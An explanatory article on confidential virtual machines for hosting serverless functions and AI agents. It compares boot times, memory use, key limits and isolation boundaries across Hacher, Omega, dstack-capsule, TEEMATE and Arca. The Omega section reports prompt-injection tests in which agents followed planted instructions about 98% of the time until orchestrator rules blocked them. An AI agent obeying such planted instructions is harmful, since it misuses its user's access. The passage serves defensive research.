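### Why starting takes seconds

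Sabanic, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Serverless Computing*, measured a boot time of about 8.3 seconds for a SEV-SNP virtual machine with Linux, compared with 3.7 seconds for an ordinary virtual machine on the same server. A confidential VM needs several extra steps:

1. The processor generates a key and encrypts the machine's initial memory.
2. The platform hashes the initial contents for attestation.
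3. The guest validates its memory, which confirms that each page belongs to it. In this set-up, each 4 KB page took 24 microseconds, or about 6 seconds per gigabyte.
4. The guest obtains a signed attestation report.

Software can postpone validating a page until it needs it, which shortens the boot but slows the program later.

Hashing the guest's kernel took up to 1.1 seconds. This figure is only a rough guide, because the paper also gives 1.1 seconds for hashing a different set of components without the processor's special hashing instructions. Producing the signed report takes much less time. Niroula and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which attestation typically took under 10 milliseconds.

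Boot times also vary widely between systems. Ramaswamy, Zhang and Ahmad (2026), in *Reducio*, list four of the times below:

| Confidential VM | Boot time |
|---|---|
| Linux guest, Sabanic and colleagues | 8.3 s |
| Kata Containers | 6.8 s |
| Gramine-TDX, a small operating system for one application | 3.0 s |
| Kata Containers with a microVM | 0.33 s |
| SEVeriFast, a shortened start procedure for microVMs | 0.33 s |

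The last two times suggest that memory encryption alone doesn't require a wait of several seconds, though all these times come from different set-ups and may end at different points. In Sabanic and colleagues' test, the virtual machine monitor and the guest operating system took most of the boot time.

Judged by start time alone, one confidential VM per session is realistic, because an 8.3-second start would add only 0.7% to a 20-minute session. If every 0.3-second tool call had its own confidential VM, an 8.3-second start would take up 97% of the total time, and even a 0.33-second start would take up about half.

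### Memory and the limit on keys

Sabanic and colleagues also ran up to 500 empty Python functions at once. 500 functions used about 168 GB (336 MB each) when each had its own confidential VM, compared with about 8.5 GB (17 MB each) with microVMs.

Much of this difference comes from memory sharing. Linux can find identical pages in different virtual machines and keep a single copy, but identical pages look different once the processor has encrypted them with different keys. When Niroula and colleagues ran an image-recognition function in four virtual machines, the four together used about 4 GB with page sharing, 9.2 GB without it, and 10 GB as confidential VMs. A platform that has already turned off sharing between customers, because it can leak information, would therefore need only about 9% more memory for confidential VMs in this case. For a minimal function, the increase was 18%.

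The number of encryption keys sets a separate limit. The processor in Sabanic and colleagues' server supported 509 keys, so 10,000 agents would need at least 20 such servers, however little memory each agent used. The server had 1,024 GB of memory, which would run out before the keys if each agent needed more than about 2 GB.

Confidential VMs also make it harder to free memory by suspending idle agents. The host can't read the memory it would have to copy into a snapshot, and each new machine has a different encryption key. Sabanic and colleagues call snapshots impractical for this reason. A platform would have to keep idle agents in memory or shut them down and restart them later.

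Once a confidential VM is running, how much it slows a program depends on the workload. Many of the functions that Niroula and colleagues tested slowed by less than 10%, but image recognition took 348 milliseconds instead of 201. Its threads often waited for each other, and each time a virtual processor went idle, control passed to the hypervisor, which takes longer when the VM is encrypted. When the team kept the virtual processors busy during these waits, image recognition took about 31 milliseconds with or without encryption. Doing the same for idle agents would waste processor time.

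Networking can also be slower, because data must pass through an unencrypted buffer that the host can read, so programs must encrypt anything private first. In one of Sabanic and colleagues' tests, a SEV-SNP machine reached 17% of an ordinary virtual machine's network throughput.

### Hacher's compartments

Sabanic and colleagues' system, Hacher, runs many functions in one confidential VM, each in its own protected compartment. It relies on four privilege levels that AMD provides inside a SEV-SNP VM. Software at a higher level controls which memory pages the lower levels may use.

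A small program called the monitor runs at the highest level, the functions run one level below it, and Linux runs below the functions. Linux receives requests and fetches files, but it can't read the functions' memory. The cloud provider can therefore manage Linux without access to the accounting firm's ledger.

To start functions quickly, the monitor prepares a template process with Python and the necessary libraries already loaded. It checks the template's hash, lets the process finish its set-up, then makes its memory read-only. Each new function gets a compartment that shares the template's pages by copy-on-write, as with restored snapshots, but inside the encrypted machine.

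Attestation also reuses earlier work, because the monitor hashes itself and the template once and keeps the results. For later requests to the same function, it hashes only the input and output and adds them to the report. This takes about 0.25 milliseconds, and the customer can still check the whole chain from the processor to the answer. Sabanic and colleagues call this method differential attestation.

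Starting a compartment took 10.3 milliseconds with a template ready and 2.4 seconds with no template loaded. Neither figure includes starting the confidential VM, which took about 4 seconds longer with Hacher inside than without it. Hacher can also validate its memory in advance to speed up later starts, but validating 16 GB added 238 seconds to the boot.

By the team's figures, 500 empty functions would need about 177 MB of memory: 147 MB for the shared template and 60 KB for each function. Agents would benefit less from sharing because they load their own data and libraries. If each agent changed 100 MB, 500 agents would need about 50 GB.

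The drawback of this density is that functions from different customers depend on the same monitor. It separates them by controlling each function's page tables, which determine the memory a program can reach. A flaw in the monitor could expose every function in the machine, whereas separate confidential VMs have separate keys. The trusted software has 1.1 million lines of code, compared with 4.8 million in a confidential VM with Linux, but that is still a lot to check. Hacher also recreates a compartment when the next request comes from a different user, to avoid reusing one user's leftover data for another.

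Templates bring back the problem of keeping a warm pool for every image. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured 21 Python templates that took up about 5.15 GiB, roughly 250 MB each, and a large platform might need tens of thousands. Their system, Reducio, only partly prepares some templates, for example by loading Python but not the function's libraries. They report that it uses 64% less memory on average than earlier designs, although functions that start from a partial template take longer.

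They also object that designs based on AMD's privilege levels work only on AMD processors and require changes to the host's hypervisor. Reducio runs on Intel TDX and puts its monitor inside the guest's Linux kernel, where it checks every change to protected memory.

Hacher was designed for short functions, and it runs each one to the end before switching to another. An agent that waited several seconds for a model's reply would occupy its processor the whole time. Files from outside the template must also match a hash listed in advance, which is hard to arrange for packages an agent chooses as it works.

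### Omega and AI agents

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) applies the same idea to agents. Its system, Omega, comes from much of the same team at the Technical University of Munich. Omega runs many agents in one confidential VM and connects that VM to a GPU that also protects its memory from the host. The accounting firm's agent could therefore send parts of the ledger to its model without exposing them to the cloud provider.

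Omega puts a monitor at the highest privilege level. A trusted platform and an orchestrator run at the next level, and the agents and the model run below them. Agents have no direct access to the network or disk. Their messages to tools and other agents go through the orchestrator, which checks each one against the user's rules and records it in a tamper-evident log.

Omega started an agent in about 0.1 seconds, compared with 18.1 seconds for a new confidential VM, but this was still 3.3 times as long as a container took. It used about a tenth of the memory that separate confidential VMs needed. On a set of web tasks, each turn was 5 to 20% faster than with one confidential VM per agent, but 36% slower on average than with containers and an unprotected GPU.

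These results leave out attestation. Checking the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent's software 1.6 seconds. Omega can reuse most of these checks for later requests, which then need about 0.2 seconds to attest the input and output.

The tested prototype also didn't use the privilege levels or a verified boot, so the measured agents lacked the hardware boundary that the design places between them and the platform. Bodea and colleagues timed a switch between privilege levels separately and estimated that such switches would add at most 0.03% to a task's running time. This is good evidence that the boundary would be fast, but it doesn't test how well the boundary would isolate the agents from the platform.

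Omega's platform is also built on Linux, so the agents depend on more trusted code than a small monitor would contain. As with Hacher, page tables separate the agents. An attacker who took over the platform could reach every agent in the machine.

The orchestrator's rules also limit how an agent can misuse its own access, which memory encryption can't do. For example, the accounting firm could allow its agent to send email only to listed addresses. In tests with planted instructions, attacks succeeded about 98% of the time without rules and never with them. Each check took about 40 milliseconds.

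The team wrote both the attacks and the rules, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the rules would block attacks nobody anticipated. For one of the five types of attack, the defence was to ask the user for confirmation, which works only if the user notices the problem. Blocking an attack also doesn't ensure that the agent resumes its task. With the best of three models, the agent made the correct tool call in 99% of cases without an attack, 71% of cases with an attack, and 81% of cases with an attack and the rules on.

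Bodea and colleagues also simulated 10,000 agents on 64 servers over 12 hours. With one confidential VM per agent, the median scheduling delay was 1.8 seconds, about twice as long as with containers. A typical user might accept that, but the 99th percentile was 38 seconds, about 22 times as long as with containers.

### Ordinary containers in one confidential VM

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) take a simpler approach in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*. Their system, dstack-capsule, runs many Kubernetes pods in one TDX machine. The team works at the electronics company OPPO and at Phala, which is involved in developing dstack, so these are the developers' own measurements.

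After the machine boots, it installs the system software that needs special privileges. A one-way switch then blocks any new pod that requests such privileges. Each pod can request signed evidence that includes a hash of its own configuration, so the accounting firm can check both its own agent's pod and the machine it runs on. Producing this evidence takes about 24 milliseconds.

Yang and colleagues compared this with Confidential Containers, an open-source project that gives each pod its own virtual machine:

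| | Many pods in one machine | One machine per pod |
|---|---|---|
| Creation request to pod ready | 6.25 s | 8.85 s |
| Shared memory | 793 MB | None |
| Extra memory per idle pod | 2 MB | 2,075 MB |
| Pods in 64 GB | 86 | About 30 |

The 86 pods used only 1.1 GB, and a Kubernetes setting stopped the test before memory ran out. But the pods were idle. If each agent needed 1 GB for its own work, about 63 would fit in the shared machine and 20 in separate machines, so the advantage would be about threefold. Sharing also saved less than a third of the start time, because the added security checks took 3 to 4 seconds.

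The pods share one Linux kernel. Container features keep them apart, and each pod's stored files have a separate encryption key. An agent that exploited a kernel flaw could still read other agents' memory, because the processor's encryption protects memory from the host but not from software already inside the virtual machine. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a break-in could do more damage than with separate machines. This boundary is weak for customers who may attack each other, and large hosts have mostly abandoned it in favour of microVMs.

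### TEEMATE and enclaves shared between containers

Intel's older SGX technology protects part of a single program, called an enclave, instead of a virtual machine. *TEEMATE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier systems assumed only the process that created an enclave could use it. The processor checks a page's address but not which process is using it, so TEEMATE lets several containers share the same enclave pages, with a separate thread for each.

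Creating an enclave and loading its software took almost 10 seconds, while connecting a new container to an existing enclave with TEEMATE took 2 to 3 milliseconds. Whole requests finished 4.5 to 7 times faster than when each had its own enclave. With 64 requests at once, TEEMATE used between a fifth and about a third of the memory that separate enclaves needed. For a single request, it used more memory, 207 MB instead of 114 MB.

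The shared enclave relies only on V8 isolates to keep customers' JavaScript apart. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker than giving each container its own enclave. A bug in V8 could expose all the customers in the enclave, and an agent that needs a Linux shell couldn't use this version. They also tried the idea on SEV-SNP, but only confirmed that several processes could share a confidential VM's pages.

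*Arca* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each container its own protected environment. It leaves the container management software outside that environment, so there is less code to trust than in Confidential Containers. The paper reports better performance in most benchmarks. But on SEV or TDX, each container still needs its own confidential VM, so the limit on keys remains.

The shared designs give up different parts of the separation between agents:

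| Design | What the agents share | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| One confidential VM each | The server's hardware | Separate keys and the processor's checks |
| Hacher | A monitor | Page tables that the monitor controls |
| Omega | A trusted platform based on Linux | Page tables that the platform controls |
| dstack-capsule | A Linux kernel | Container features |
| TEEMATE | An enclave and a JavaScript engine | V8 isolates |

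A platform could instead give each customer one confidential VM and use the weaker boundaries only between that customer's agents. The accounting firm and the retailer would have separate keys, while 20 of the firm's agents shared one kernel. On a server with 509 keys, the limit would apply to the number of customers, not agents. The firm would still need stronger separation if it had to keep its own clients' data apart.

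### Where memory encryption stops

Security researchers demonstrated physical attacks on memory encryption in 2025. These attacks require attaching special equipment to the server's memory, so a remote intruder can't carry them out with software alone. AMD and Intel define their protection mainly as a defense against a hostile host or hypervisor, and they consider such physical attacks out of scope.

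Hacher and Omega don't close this gap, because their threat models also exclude physical attacks, as well as side channels. The accounting firm therefore still has to trust the people who can open the server. Attestation doesn't show who has physical access to a processor, and an attacker who extracted the processor's signing key could sign false attestation reports.
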